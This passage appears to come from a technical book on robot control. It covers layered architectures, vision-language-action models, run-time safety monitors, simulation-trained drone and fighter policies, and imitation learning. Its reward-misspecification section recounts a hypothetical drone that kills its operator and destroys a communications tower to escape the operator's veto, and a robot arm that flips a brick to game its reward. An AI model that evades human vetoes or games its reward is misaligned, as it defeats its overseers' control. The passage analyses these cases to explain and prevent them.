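Gat also points out that purely reactive robots have no memory of earlier readings. Sonar pulses can bounce off a smooth surface at an angle and never return, so a trolley with a flat metal side may briefly disappear from the readings. The robot may then drive into it, even though it detected the trolley half a second earlier. Adding layers also became difficult, because higher layers interfered with the internal workings of lower ones, and a small change to a low layer could mean redesigning the whole controller. The most ambitious robot of this type, Herbert, collected drink cans in an office, and Gat found no record that it ever completed the task without a mistake.

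### Three layers at three speeds

Around 1990, at least three groups working more or less independently settled on a design that keeps both the reflexes and the planner. It has a *controller* that connects sensors to motors, a *sequencer* that chooses which of the controller's behaviours to use, and a *deliberator* that does the slow calculations. These three parts run as separate processes, so the robot can brake while it is still planning. Gat explains the division by how each part uses memory. The controller stores almost nothing, the sequencer stores what has happened so far, and the deliberator predicts what will happen.

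The controller of Gat's robot Alfred constantly ran a short safety routine that stopped the robot when sonar detected an obstacle in an inner zone and slowed it when one entered an outer zone. A single reading of an obstacle in the outer zone slowed Alfred down, but it sped up again only after several clear readings in a row. The robot therefore stayed slow in cluttered places even when many sonar pulses failed to return.

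In the yard, Alfred's software would slow the robot when the trolley entered the outer zone and stop it when the trolley reached the inner one. The robot would not swerve, because the controller has no information about which side is better when an obstacle is straight ahead. The sequencer chooses the side by turning the robot a little one way, then the other, and widening the angle until the robot can move forward. If this takes too long, the sequencer can request another route from the deliberator. If the worker walks on, the robot gradually speeds up again without any need to change the plan.

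Alfred entered two events at a robot contest in 1993. It came second in one and was the only robot to finish the other, a delivery through a maze. One person had written its contest software in three days. Two events are a small sample, but neither reflexes nor a plan alone would have been enough for the maze. Gat concedes that a sufficiently fast planner would make the layers unnecessary. How fast it must be depends on how quickly the surroundings change, and in his experience no planner was fast enough for realistic surroundings.

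### The military version

The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took layering much further in 4D/RCS, a design for military ground vehicles. Albus (2002), in *4D/RCS A Reference Model Architecture for Intelligent Unmanned Ground Vehicles*, gives every level its own sensing, world model and planner. Each level looks about ten times as far ahead as the one below it and plans about a tenth as often:

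| Level | Looks ahead | Can plan again every | Its part in the yard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servo | 0.05 seconds | 0.005 seconds | Signals to the wheel motors and brakes |
| Primitive | 0.5 seconds | 0.05 seconds | Steering and speed |
| Subsystem | 5 seconds | 0.5 seconds | A path round the trolley |
| Vehicle | About a minute | 5 seconds | The crossing from gate to door |

Higher levels plan for groups of vehicles, up to 24 hours ahead for a battalion. When the worker appears, the robot may travel up to a metre before the subsystem level has a new path, but the levels below can slow it in the meantime. Every node, at every time scale, also has an operator interface through which a person can enter commands, override the software, drive remotely or pause the machine. This lets the robot work semi-autonomously, with a person choosing the route while software steers, or the reverse.

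The U.S. Army tested 4D/RCS on the vehicles of its Demo III programme. The vehicles regularly covered more than a kilometre of woods, hills and rough trails without intervention, although people sometimes had to stop them and some got hopelessly stuck. Albus, who worked on the design, calls the results extremely impressive but gives no success rate. The vehicles ran only the three lowest levels, so the tests provide little evidence about the levels that handle tactics. Their lidar also registered clouds of dust and smoke as solid obstacles, and as an interim remedy the vehicles stopped and waited for the dust to clear. Albus wrote that people widely expected such vehicles to be capable of delivering supplies by 2010, which was 16 years before the Lava regiment's supply run.

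The American fighter pilot John Boyd described combat as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, or OODA, and slides from NIST label nodes of 4D/RCS as OODA loops. Observing, deciding and acting correspond well to three stages of the robot's control loop. Orienting covers more than processing, because it includes the experience and training through which a pilot interprets what he observes. Boyd expected people to revise their interpretation as they fought, whereas a frozen model applies the same rule however the fight goes. Boyd was also describing a contest in which the side that completes its cycle faster can leave the other reacting to a situation that no longer exists. A robot's control loop contains no opponent unless engineers model one. A servo loop that runs 200 times a second keeps the wheels on course but gives no advantage over an enemy if the vehicle has misinterpreted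 the situation.

### One network from instruction to movement

In all these designs, people wrote the rules that connect what the robot perceives to what it does. A vision-language-action model (VLA) instead learns this connection. It is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary words and outputs movements. Its larger part, the backbone, is a vision-language model already trained on huge numbers of images and texts. Engineers attach a smaller network called an action head and train it on recorded demonstrations of robots doing tasks. The output is usually an action chunk, a short series of movements that the robot carries out while the network computes the next chunk.

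A robot with a vision-language-action (VLA) model could in principle follow the instruction "take this box to the green door and stay clear of the trolley" even if nobody had programmed it to recognize green doors. The published tests mostly involve robot arms and humanoids handling objects on a table, so it is still unclear how well this ability carries over to outdoor vehicles.

The drawback is that VLAs with large backbones are slow. *UniFS* (2026) puts their control rate at only 1 to 10 cycles per second (hertz, Hz). Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)*, point out that the largest versions of Google DeepMind's RT-2 ran far too slowly for reactive control. Developers therefore turned to smaller backbones. Those in Physical Intelligence's π0 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1 have 2 to 3 billion parameters. Smaller backbones make the robot quicker,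 but they generally understand instructions and unfamiliar scenes less well.

Many recent designs split the model in two. A slow part interprets the scene and the instruction, and a fast part moves the body using the slow part's latest result. In GR00T N1 the two parts are separate modules, while a design called Fast-in-Slow builds the fast part into the slow one. *NebulaVLA* (2026) runs its slow part at about 10 Hz and its fast part at about 20 Hz. *Leap-VLA* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Helix, from the company Figure, combines a model of 7 billion parameters at 7 to 9 Hz with one of 80 million at 200 Hz. Engineers often call the slow part System 2 and the fast part System 1, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's names for deliberate and automatic thinking, which the textbook chapter *Agent Architectures and Hierarchical Control* describes. The two parts resemble Gat's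 deliberator and controller at least as closely. One difference is that a person could read and check all of Alfred's basic behaviours, which fitted into fewer than 200 lines of code.

Wang and colleagues, most of whom work at XPENG Robotics, measured the benefit of the split in a simulator where the world keeps moving while the network computes. When the two parts ran in lockstep, enlarging the backbone from 0.8 to 8 billion parameters cut the control rate from 9.7 to 4.1 Hz. When they ran independently, the rate stayed at 20 Hz for every backbone size, and the success rate rose by 1 to 6 percentage points. On a real humanoid robot, the split version succeeded in 23 of 24 attempts to pick up an object and put it down elsewhere, compared with 16 of 24 for the lockstep version. The improvement is probably real, because a gap at least that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time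 if the two versions were equally good. However, the comparison is with the developers' own baseline.

The split creates a new problem because the fast part combines a fresh image with an interpretation that may be a second or two old. In the yard, the slow part's last result may describe a clear path even though the newest image shows a trolley. Yang and colleagues at the carmaker Leapmotor tested this on simulated tasks with a robot arm. A model succeeded 97.5% of the time when the interpretation was refreshed at the same rate in training and in use. Success fell to 61.4% when they trained the two parts in step but then refreshed the interpretation only every two seconds, which is also how long the delivery robot has before it reaches the worker.

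They recovered most of the loss, raising success to 95.5%, by training the fast part on old interpretations paired with fresh images and giving it each interpretation's age as an extra input. Wang and colleagues also train on mismatched pairs but leave out the age, so the network must learn from the data how much weight to give each source. Neither paper compares the two methods directly. At 95.5%, a robot making 100 deliveries a day would fail four or five times, which may be tolerable with boxes on a table but not with people in a yard.

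### Acting, and the cost of delay

Choosing a path does not keep the robot on it. Wheels slip, slopes pull sideways and motors respond a little differently from one day to the next. A feedback controller handles this by repeatedly measuring the gap between where the robot should be and where it is, then correcting some share of the gap. For a robot that is y metres to one side of its line, a simple version is

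yₜ₊₁ = yₜ − K · yₜ₋d

K is the share of the measured error that the controller corrects in each cycle, and d is the age of the measurement in cycles. With K = 0.5 and no delay, a robot that starts 1 metre too far to the left is 50 centimetres off after one cycle, 25 after two and 12.5 after three.

If every measurement is three cycles old, the same controller fails. The robot reaches its line after two cycles, but the readings still place it a metre to the left, so the controller keeps steering right. The robot swings 1.25 metres to the right, then 1.5 metres to the left, and the swings keep growing. With K = 0.2, it overshoots by only about 20 centimetres and then settles, but it takes longer to get back to the line. A controller with delayed readings therefore has to steer gently, which makes it slow to dodge a trolley.

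This is why the control rates of VLAs matter. At 4.1 Hz, each cycle takes about a quarter of a second and the delivery robot travels half a metre in that time, compared with 10 centimetres at 20 Hz. A long action chunk is similar to a delay because its later movements are based on an old image. Wang and colleagues replace each chunk as soon as the next one arrives and skip the movements whose time has already passed.

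Each action also changes what the sensors measure next, so an error in one step can affect later ones. Feedback removes many of these errors. If a wheel slips, the next measurement includes the slip and the controller corrects it. Feedback does not remove an error in the measurement itself, however. If the position estimate is half a metre off, even a perfect controller will hold the robot half a metre from where it should be.

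Sometimes the loop makes an error larger. Gat describes a robot that follows a wall by sonar, steering towards the wall when the measured distance grows. If it turns too far towards the wall, the pulses glance off and don't return, so the wall seems very far away. The controller then steers further towards the wall, which makes the readings worse, until the robot hits the wall or a safety routine stops it. Alfred's software rejected any reading much larger than the last known distance, and stopped the robot after two metres without a valid one.

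A learned policy can get into the same kind of spiral. A small steering error gives the camera a view that was rare in the training data, so the next action is a little worse, which makes the next view rarer still. If each cycle carried a 1% chance of an error from which the policy never recovered, only 37% of runs would still be on course after 100 cycles, or five seconds at 20 Hz. Real policies do recover from many errors, so it matters how far off course they can get and still recover.

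### A simple controller as a guard

Nobody can check how a network with billions of parameters will behave in every situation it may meet. Run-time assurance instead uses a small program, called a monitor, to check the robot while the learned controller drives. If the robot is about to break a set limit, such as a maximum speed or a minimum distance from obstacles, the monitor switches control to a simple backup controller, which in a yard may only need to brake. Engineers verify the monitor and the backup, by mathematical proof if possible, and can then limit the harm from the learned controller without understanding how it works.

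The monitor has to switch early enough for the backup to succeed. A robot moving at speed v, with reaction delay t and braking rate a, stops within a distance of v·t + v²/(2a). At 2 metres per second, with a quarter-second delay and braking at 2 metres per second squared, the distance is 1.5 metres. The learned controller may therefore try to steer round the trolley until the robot is slightly more than 1.5 metres away. If it has found no way past by then, the backup brakes.

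The guarantee holds only if its assumptions do. On ice, the brakes may slow the robot by only 0.5 metres per second squared, and it then needs 4.5 metres to stop. The worker appeared 4 metres ahead, so even instant detection would not have prevented the collision, and the envelope should have included a lower speed beside the van. The monitor also depends on its sensors. With the Demo III lidar, it would have braked for every cloud of dust, which is safe in a yard but could leave a supply vehicle stopped in the open under fire.

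The early safety routines in Brooks's and Gat's robots were similar to this method, though neither Brooks nor Gat proved that they worked. The automatic ground-collision system on American F-16 fighters is a mature example, with a human pilot in place of the learned controller. If the system computes that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it rolls the wings level, pulls up and gives control back to the pilot.

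This method suits speed, altitude, distance and position because sensors can measure them and engineers can set numerical limits on them. Sensors can't measure whether a person is a lawful target, and engineers can't express that as a numerical limit. The machine can hold its fire as a backup action, but the monitor has no reliable signal for when to order this. It could only use other classifiers, which have the same weaknesses as the one they would be checking.

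Yang and colleagues took a small step towards a monitor for judgement. Their robot kept handling objects even when the instruction did not fit the scene, so they trained an additional output that checks for a mismatch and freezes the robot if it finds one. They report that this did not reduce performance on tasks the robot could do. But the check is itself a trained network, so it has no proof of correctness, and it tests only whether an instruction can be carried out in the scene, which is much easier than judging whether anyone should carry it out.

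Run-time assurance can keep a combat robot inside a geographical boundary, which limits where a mistaken judgement can do harm but does not correct the judgement. In the Zaporizhzhia strike, as Ukrainian investigators reconstruct it, any boundary that let the drone reach the petrol station would also have let the software choose its target there.

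## Training in simulation before deployment

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes a racing drone called Swift whose policy was trained for 100 million simulated steps in 50 minutes on a single desktop computer. A real drone would have needed days of continuous flying to complete as many steps. But a policy trained in a simulator then has to work on a real machine in the air or on the ground, and the simulator only approximates the machine and its surroundings.

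### How reinforcement learning works

Reinforcement learning repeats a short cycle. The policy picks an action, the simulator returns a reward, and the training program estimates whether things went better or worse than expected. It then adjusts the parameters so that actions with better-than-expected results become more likely. The goal is to find the parameters θ that maximize

J(θ) = E[ r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … ]

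Here rₜ is the reward at step t, E means the average over many runs, and γ is the discount factor from the planning equation in the previous section.

During training the policy outputs a probability for each action instead of a single choice, so that the robot tries alternatives. Call the probability of action a after observation o π(a | o; θ). The simplest training method, the policy gradient, changes the parameters after an attempt by the rule

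θ ← θ + α · A · ∇ log π(a | o; θ)

The last term is the direction to move the parameters to make the action just taken more likely. A is the advantage, the total reward that followed the action minus the total that the program predicted. A positive advantage moves the parameters in that direction, and a negative one moves them the opposite way. The number α sets the step size.

Suppose the delivery robot has stopped in front of the trolley and can pass it on the right, which earns 6 points, or take the longer way round on the left, which earns 2. Its policy has one parameter, θ, which sets the probability of passing on the right, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). With θ = 0, p is 50% and the expected reward is 4 points. The robot tries the right and earns 6, so the advantage is +2. For this policy, the last term in the rule is 1 − p after a pass on the right and −p after one on the left. With α = 0.5,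 θ rises by 0.5 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.5, and p rises to 62%.

The expected reward is now about 4.5 points. If the robot next tries the left, it earns 2 points, and the advantage is about −2.5. The update adds 0.5 × (−2.5) × (−0.62), or about 0.77, to θ, and p rises to 78%. Both the good attempt and the bad one moved the policy towards the right, although nobody told the program which side was correct.

Real training is much noisier. A good turn may earn its reward only seconds later, and a bad action sometimes gets a good result by luck, so programs average over many attempts. The expected reward is also unknown in advance. Swift's developers used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common method that trains a second network, the critic, to estimate it. PPO also limits how far one update can shift the policy, because a large step based on a noisy estimate can ruin a policy that already works. The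 critic received the drone's exact simulated position, which the policy did not. The real flights didn't require this information, because the critic is used only during training.

### Getting the policy out of the simulator

A policy can become very good at flying a simulated drone whose motors are a little stronger than the real ones. Domain randomisation is meant to prevent this by randomly varying mass, drag, motor strength or delay from run to run, so that training maximises the average reward across many simulated worlds rather than the reward in one.

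In the previous section's braking example, the delivery robot needed 1.5 metres to stop at a braking rate of 2 metres per second squared. A policy trained only with those brakes can learn to start braking 1.5 metres from the trolley, and it will hit the trolley if the real brakes are half as strong. If the simulator picks a random braking rate between 1 and 3 for each run, the policy has to start braking at 2.5 metres to be safe in every run, unless it can tell from the first moments of braking how well the wheels grip. Braking earlier makes the robot safer but slower. It will still hit the trolley on the ice from the earlier example, where the braking rate was 0.5, because the training range didn't include rates that low.

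Swift's developers measured how the real drone differed from the simulated one. They flew it round the track for about 50 seconds while a motion-capture system of fixed cameras recorded its position very accurately. They then modelled how far the drone's own position estimates and its accelerations differed from the simulated ones, added these errors to the simulator, and trained the policy for another 20 million steps. In their simulated tests with realistic errors, this policy completed the track, while a policy trained with domain randomisation could not finish a lap. But the developers built both policies themselves, and a racing team from Delft later did very well with randomisation.

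### Racing against champions

Swift raced in June 2022 in a hangar at Dübendorf Airport near Zurich, according to the University of Zurich's *Drone race*. Each race was three laps of a 75-metre course with seven gates, against one of three champion pilots who had practised there for a week. Swift relied on its own cameras and inertial sensor. It won 15 of 25 races: 5 of 9 against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper.

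An evenly matched racer would win at least 15 of 25 races about 21% of the time, so Swift's 15 wins alone are weak evidence that it was better. Its speed is stronger evidence. Swift's fastest race was half a second quicker than the best human one, and only two of its ten losses came from being slower. In the other eight, it hit a gate or its opponent. Kaufmann and colleagues also point out that the equipment wasn't quite equal. Swift reacted in 40 milliseconds, against about 220 for an expert pilot, while the pilots' cameras supplied four times as many images per second.

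*Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023) describes another learned policy that beat the same three pilots in time trials that month. That policy got near-perfect position data from motion capture, so its times are hard to compare with the pilots' times.

The organisers of a drone race in Abu Dhabi on 11 and 12 April 2025 banned this kind of help at every stage, including tuning at the track. Each drone had one forward-facing camera and an inertial sensor. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning system, built at Delft University of Technology. Its fastest time for two laps through eleven gates was 16.56 seconds, and it eliminated three human world champions in three heats.

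None of the three human opponents has a recorded time in the heat against the Delft drone, and the drone has none in the final either. The humans probably crashed or missed a gate, so the heats measured reliability as much as speed. The drone was still clearly faster when it finished, since the best human time in the tournament's other heats was 19.14 seconds. Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* wrongly says that the drone flew without a preloaded map. Its software used a map of the gates to predict where each should appear in the image, and an unknown course would have been a much harder test.

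The Delft team relied on domain randomisation, varying most of the simulated drone's physical properties by 40 or 50%. On the fastest lap, the real forces sometimes differed from the standard model by more than 30%, and the drone kept flying. Real lap times were also close to simulated ones. This shows that randomisation can be enough for control at racing speed, but it doesn't refute Swift's developers, because a randomised policy's chances depend on what engineers vary and by how much. As with the cautious braking policy, greater reliability meant slower flight. The most reliable network succeeded in 38 of 43 flights but took about 23 seconds, while the one that won the main time trial took about 17 and succeeded in 5 of 7. The networks also differed in their rewards, so randomisation doesn't fully explain these results.

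The simulator was much worse at predicting crashes than times because it did not accurately model errors in the position estimate. Such errors caused both of the winning network's crashes. Hard turns and vibration pushed the accelerometer past its limit of 16 times gravity, its readings became meaningless, and the software lost track of where the drone was. The team programmed the software to use predicted accelerations at such moments, and the next three flights all succeeded. Camera cables also bent under load and picked up interference, which corrupted between 8% and 75% of the images across ten flights. Varying the drone's mass or thrust in the simulator does not prepare a policy for cable faults that the simulator leaves out.

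At a drone racing championship in Abu Dhabi on 21 and 22 January 2026, the world champion MinChan Kim beat an autonomous drone from the city's Technology Innovation Institute by five races to four under the same sensor rules, according to the organiser, A2RL. The institute's drone had flown the fastest lap of the championship, but it struck a gate in the deciding race. *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026), published by the institute, quotes one of its researchers, Aaesha Al Shehhi, as saying that Kim could recover after a fall and the drone could not. Unfamiliar lighting could disrupt the camera, and disturbances from a nearby drone could disrupt the other sensors. She said the team had trained with simulated disturbances, but in a real race "you only discover the problems after the flight".

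The two Abu Dhabi contests had different machines and pilots, so their results don't establish a trend in either direction. Drone Champions League has announced another live autonomous race for November 2026 in Columbus, Ohio, in which the machines will race each other.

### Self-play

Swift's policy had no information about its opponent. It flew as fast as it could whether ahead or behind, and four of its losses were collisions with the other drone. The Delft system had the same weakness, and in a race between four autonomous drones it caught up with slower drones and hit one. In January 2026 only one of four drones finished such a race.

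Self-play trains a policy against copies of itself, so the opponents improve as the policy does. However, the policy may learn habits that work only against the opponents it has met. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Four simulated drones that trained together settled on complementary racing lines and almost never collided. But when each policy raced against copies of itself, the drones completed only about 60% of the race on average, because each policy had learned to race alongside its three training partners.

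Their remedy, league play, keeps a pool of opponents that includes old versions of the policy and policies trained in other ways, some of which ignore other drones. In 64,000 simulated four-drone races, the league-trained policy completed more of the race than any other type. It was only slightly slower than a policy trained only to be fast, averaging 4.96 seconds per lap against 4.93. With eight copies on the track, however, average completion fell to 56%.

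Geles and colleagues then flew the policy, without further training, in nine races against Schaepper, by then a five-time Swiss champion. Five were duels, and in the other four he faced three autonomous drones. Autonomous drones won all nine. Schaepper completed about 53% of the course on average in the duels and 58% in the larger races, often because he took risks to catch up.

The title's "superhuman" needs qualifying because a motion-capture system gave each drone its own position and the exact relative position and speed of every rival, while Schaepper had a picture from one camera. The result is good evidence that self-play can teach a policy to race among others when it is given their positions. Detecting rivals with a camera is a separate problem that was still causing crashes in Abu Dhabi.

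Self-play may also reduce the need for detailed rewards. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025) describes drone-racing policies that earned a reward only for winning, not for flying fast or making progress. The policies learned to fly fast and worked on real drones without retraining, reportedly better than policies trained with the usual reward for progress.

### Air combat, simulated and flown

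Dogfights suit self-play for the same reasons races do, and the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began with them in simulation. In the final of its AlphaDogfight trials in August 2020, a program from the company Heron Systems won all five simulated dogfights against a single experienced F-16 pilot. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) gives the same score and adds that the developers had not yet trained such programs to follow safety guidelines. The fights involved only guns, and the simulator gave the program exact information about the other aircraft, so the trials did not test whether software could find an opponent with real sensors.

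DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme then moved to the X-62A, a modified F-16 that can imitate other aircraft and always carries a safety pilot. In its first flights with learned controllers, in December 2022, the X-62A flew against simulated opponents, according to Edwards AFB. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", without giving details.

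Live dogfights followed in autumn 2023, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. The X-62A flew against F-16s with human pilots, first in defensive manoeuvres and then in nose-to-nose approaches within 2,000 feet (about 600 metres). Safety pilots could disengage the software at any time, but The Aviationist's *AI Flew X-62 VISTA During Simulated Dogfight Against Manned F-16* (2024) reports the Air Force's statement that they never had to. Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall joined a flight in May 2024, but FlightGlobal notes that the threat was simulated.

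These flights are good evidence that a learned controller can fly a fighter close to another aircraft without breaking safety limits. They don't show whether it fights better than a pilot, because neither DARPA nor the Air Force published who won. The official accounts also leave it unclear how the software knew where its opponent was. If it received the position over a data link, it had far better information than it would have about a real enemy. Nobody fired a weapon. People also made many of the improvements themselves. AFRL's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* reports more than 100,000 changed lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights.

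The German company Helsing trained a controller called Centaur by self-play, and the Swedish manufacturer Saab installed it in a Gripen E fighter. They flew it three times over the Baltic Sea between 28 May and 3 June 2025. Helsing (2025) describes the flights as combat beyond visual range, in which pilots fight at long distance with radar and missiles. Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft using data from its onboard sensors, with a human on the loop, since a safety pilot could take back control at any time. It also told the pilot when to fire, which kept a human in the loop for firing. The engagements were simulated, so the aircraft fired no missiles.

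Accounts differ on whether Centaur faced a real opponent on all three flights. Helsing mentions a second Gripen with a human pilot, and Airframer reports that it was present each time. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with 'Centaur'* reports that the first two flights took place "via a simulator" and only the third was against a crewed Gripen D. The most likely explanation is that Centaur flew a real aircraft each time but faced simulated opponents on the first two flights, which would leave only one flight against a live opponent. On that flight, the testers varied speeds, angles, starting positions and the availability of data from outside command and control, according to Rocking Robots' *Saab demonstrates the future of AI in air combat*. This variation makes the flight more informative than a rehearsed demonstration, but the companies have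 published no score, and one aircraft against another over the sea in peacetime is very different from a battle with jamming and many aircraft on each side.

### Decades of experience in a day

Helsing says Centaur gains "decades of virtual air combat experience in as little as 24 hours". Antoine Bordes, the company's vice president for AI, estimated in European Security & Defence's *Saab flies Gripen E with AI* (2025) that it gains about 50 pilot-years of experience in a few hours.

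This is quite believable as a statement about quantity. If each of the 100 million steps in Swift's training represented a hundredth of a second, one desktop computer simulated about 280 hours of flying in 50 minutes. A fighter pilot who flies 200 hours a year would take 50 years to log 10,000 hours. At Swift's rate, the desktop would simulate that much flying in about 30 hours, and ten such computers would do it in about three. An air-combat simulator may be slower than a drone simulator, but a company can use more computers.

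The comparison with a pilot's experience is much less convincing. Schaepper recorded 345 laps on Swift's track during the practice week and the races, little more than half an hour of flying at five or six seconds a lap. With that and years of racing elsewhere, he won three of his nine races against a policy that had trained for hundreds of simulated hours on the same track. A person learns far more per hour than a policy trained with these methods, so an hour in the simulator isn't equivalent to an hour in a cockpit.

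Simulated hours all share the simulator's mistakes. If the simulated radar detects aircraft from slightly too far away, the policy will become very good at exploiting the extra range over 50 years of practice, and another 50 years will not correct this. A pilot's years include failed instruments, odd weather, confusing radio calls and opponents who behave stupidly, most of which nobody planned. Training on more varied situations would probably help Centaur more than training for longer. Helsing would need results against a range of pilots, in conditions not used in training, to support its claim that Centaur already has "human-level capabilities". Learning on real machines can fill some of these gaps, but at the much slower pace of real flying.

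### When the reward is wrong

Training increases a reward that engineers define, but the reward may not measure what they want, a problem called reward misspecification. *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov et al., 2017) describes a well-known case in which a simulated robot arm was supposed to pick up one toy brick and stack it on another. Part of the reward depended on the height of the first brick's underside, because the underside rises when the arm lifts the brick. The policy learned to flip the brick over, which put its underside a full brick's height above the table and earned that part of the reward without lifting the brick.

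A racing drone's reward also needs to discourage flying that works only in simulation. The quickest line through a gate may point the camera away from the next one. This doesn't matter in a simulator that supplies the exact position, but a real drone that navigates by sight can crash. Swift's reward therefore includes points for keeping the next gate in view. Leaving out a reward term can be just as harmful as choosing one badly. Geles and colleagues trained some policies for speed alone, without information about other drones, and when four copies started together, they collided at the first gate 85% of the time.

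A well-known example of a misspecified reward is hypothetical. At a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying air-defence sites but needed a human operator's approval for each strike. He said that the drone killed the operator when the operator refused permission, and that when training penalised this, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders. News outlets around the world reported this as a test result. The Air Force denied that any such simulation had taken place, and Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken and that it was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. He added that the outcome was still plausible.

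An example with numbers shows why he thought so. Say the drone finds ten sites worth 10 points each and the operator forbids three of the strikes. Obeying earns 70 points, while getting rid of the veto earns 100. A 50-point penalty for harming the operator lowers that 100 to 50, so obeying scores higher until the drone learns in training that destroying the tower also earns 100. Penalising one loophole leaves others open. Rewarding only strikes that the operator has approved removes the incentive, because a drone without an operator would then earn no points.

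The story is still a poor guide to what current systems do. Training can only reinforce actions that the policy tries in the simulator, so the engineers would have had to include an operator and a tower that the drone could attack, and then fail to notice it attacking them in run after run. Simulated brick-flipping is easier to miss because it begins with an ordinary arm movement and the score goes up as expected, so somebody had to watch what Popov and colleagues' arm was doing.

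## Learning from practice and human correction

A simulator leaves out some conditions a robot later meets, such as a worn motor, an unusual load or a loose camera cable. Software on the robot can compensate for some of these within seconds. Learning from a person's corrections or from repeated practice usually takes hours or days, because it requires collecting recordings and retraining the policy.

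### Adapting within seconds

A walking robot has no sensor for friction, but its legs respond differently to the same commands on ice than on concrete. *RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) used this difference to let a policy adjust to new ground without further training, a method called rapid motor adaptation. In simulation, the policy received z, a short list of numbers summarising the true conditions, such as friction and load. A real robot cannot access z directly, so a second network learned to estimate it from the robot's latest commands and movements. The robot then chooses its action, a = π(o, ẑ), where π is the policy, o is the robot's observations and ẑ is the estimate of z.

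Both networks were trained entirely in simulation and then run without further training on the A1, a small four-legged robot, which walked over sand, pebbles, stairs and slippery surfaces. The networks' parameters stay fixed during the walk, and only the estimate ẑ changes. Like the Lava vehicle's 3D model, ẑ is an input. Engineers can therefore test exactly the networks they will use, but the estimate may be badly wrong in conditions that the simulation never included.

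*Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds* (2022) describes a drone controller that does change some of its parameters in flight. A network trained on 12 minutes of flight data computes a few basic patterns of aerodynamic force, φ₁, φ₂ and so on, from the drone's motion. The controller predicts the wind's effect as Σ aᵢ·φᵢ and adjusts only the coefficients aᵢ. With a single pattern, a simplified version of the update is

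a ← a + k · (F − a·φ) · φ

where F is the measured force and k sets the step size. Suppose φ is 2, a is 0.5 and k is 0.1. The controller predicts a force of 1 newton, but the wind pushes with 2. The update raises a to 0.7 and the prediction to 1.4 newtons, and the next one raises the prediction to 1.64. Each update removes 40% of the remaining error, so a few are enough. In wind-tunnel tests at up to 12.1 metres per second, the drone kept much closer to its path than it did with the best existing controllers. Because so few numbers change, and in such a simple way, the developers could also prove limits on the error, which would be much harder if the whole network were changing.

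Newer systems mostly keep this division between a large frozen part and a small part that changes. The survey *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, SplitAdapter, for humanoid robots that carry things. Earlier adapters in the style of Kumar and colleagues put every condition into one list, which mixes up a heavy box with a weak motor. SplitAdapter estimates the two separately. With a 6-kilogram load, outside the training range, it completed the whole task 93.3% of the time, compared with 60% for a single-list adapter. *VLRLA* (2026) instead uses in-context reinforcement learning for VLAs, adding a record of earlier attempts to the input.

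TTT-Parkour, also in the survey, is slower and changes more. A humanoid scans an unfamiliar obstacle with depth cameras, software builds a simulated copy of it, and the policy trains on that copy before the robot tries again. The process takes less than ten minutes and has let the robot succeed on wedges, stakes and narrow beams where it had failed before. However, the robot then runs a policy that has trained only in a hastily built simulation.

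A person or a monitoring system also has to notice when conditions have changed. A monitor called RAPT does this by comparing the robot's movements with its normal pattern. With false alarms in 0.5% of runs, it detected unfamiliar conditions better than the strongest alternative, by 37% in simulation but only 12.5% on real hardware.

### Why imitation drifts, and how corrections help

A policy trained only on recordings of a skilled person is prone to the spiral of errors described earlier. Suppose the policy makes a mistake with probability ε per step as long as it stays in situations like the recorded ones. Over a run of T steps, the first mistake can come at any step. After it, the recordings offer no guidance, so in the worst case every remaining step is wrong too. The expected number of wrong steps is then about

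ε · (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) ≈ ½ · εT²

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the robot takes about 5 wrong steps per run. Researchers usually drop the factor of 1/2 and quote εT², which gives 10.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The first policy learns from an expert's demonstrations, then drives while software records the situations it gets into. The expert supplies the right action for each situation, and engineers train a new policy on the old and new data combined. After several rounds, the data include situations that the policy's own errors produce. If the error rate in those situations is still ε, the expected number of wrong steps grows only with εT, which is 0.1 in this example, a hundredth of the earlier figure. For runs ten times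 as long, the two figures would differ by a factor of a thousand.

The comparison slightly overstates DAgger's advantage. Its ε covers a wider range of situations, so reaching 0.001 takes more data and possibly a larger network. The smaller bound also requires mistakes to be repairable with limited harm, which isn't the case if one wrong turn takes a robot over a cliff. Pure imitation also often does better than its worst-case bound. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games, Super Tux Kart and Super Mario Bros., and it beat earlier methods in both. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a near-optimal planning program instead of a human.

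A person can hardly look at a recorded image and name the correct angle for each of a real robot's twelve joints. Most teams therefore use a variant in which the expert watches the robot work, takes over when it is about to fail and then hands back control. The recorded takeover becomes training data. In the HIL-SERL system, robot arms started from 20 to 30 demonstrations and practised with this supervision. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the arms reached 100% success within 1 to 2.5 hours, and by the end the person no longer had to intervene. Without corrections, success was only 49%, even with ten times as many demonstrations.

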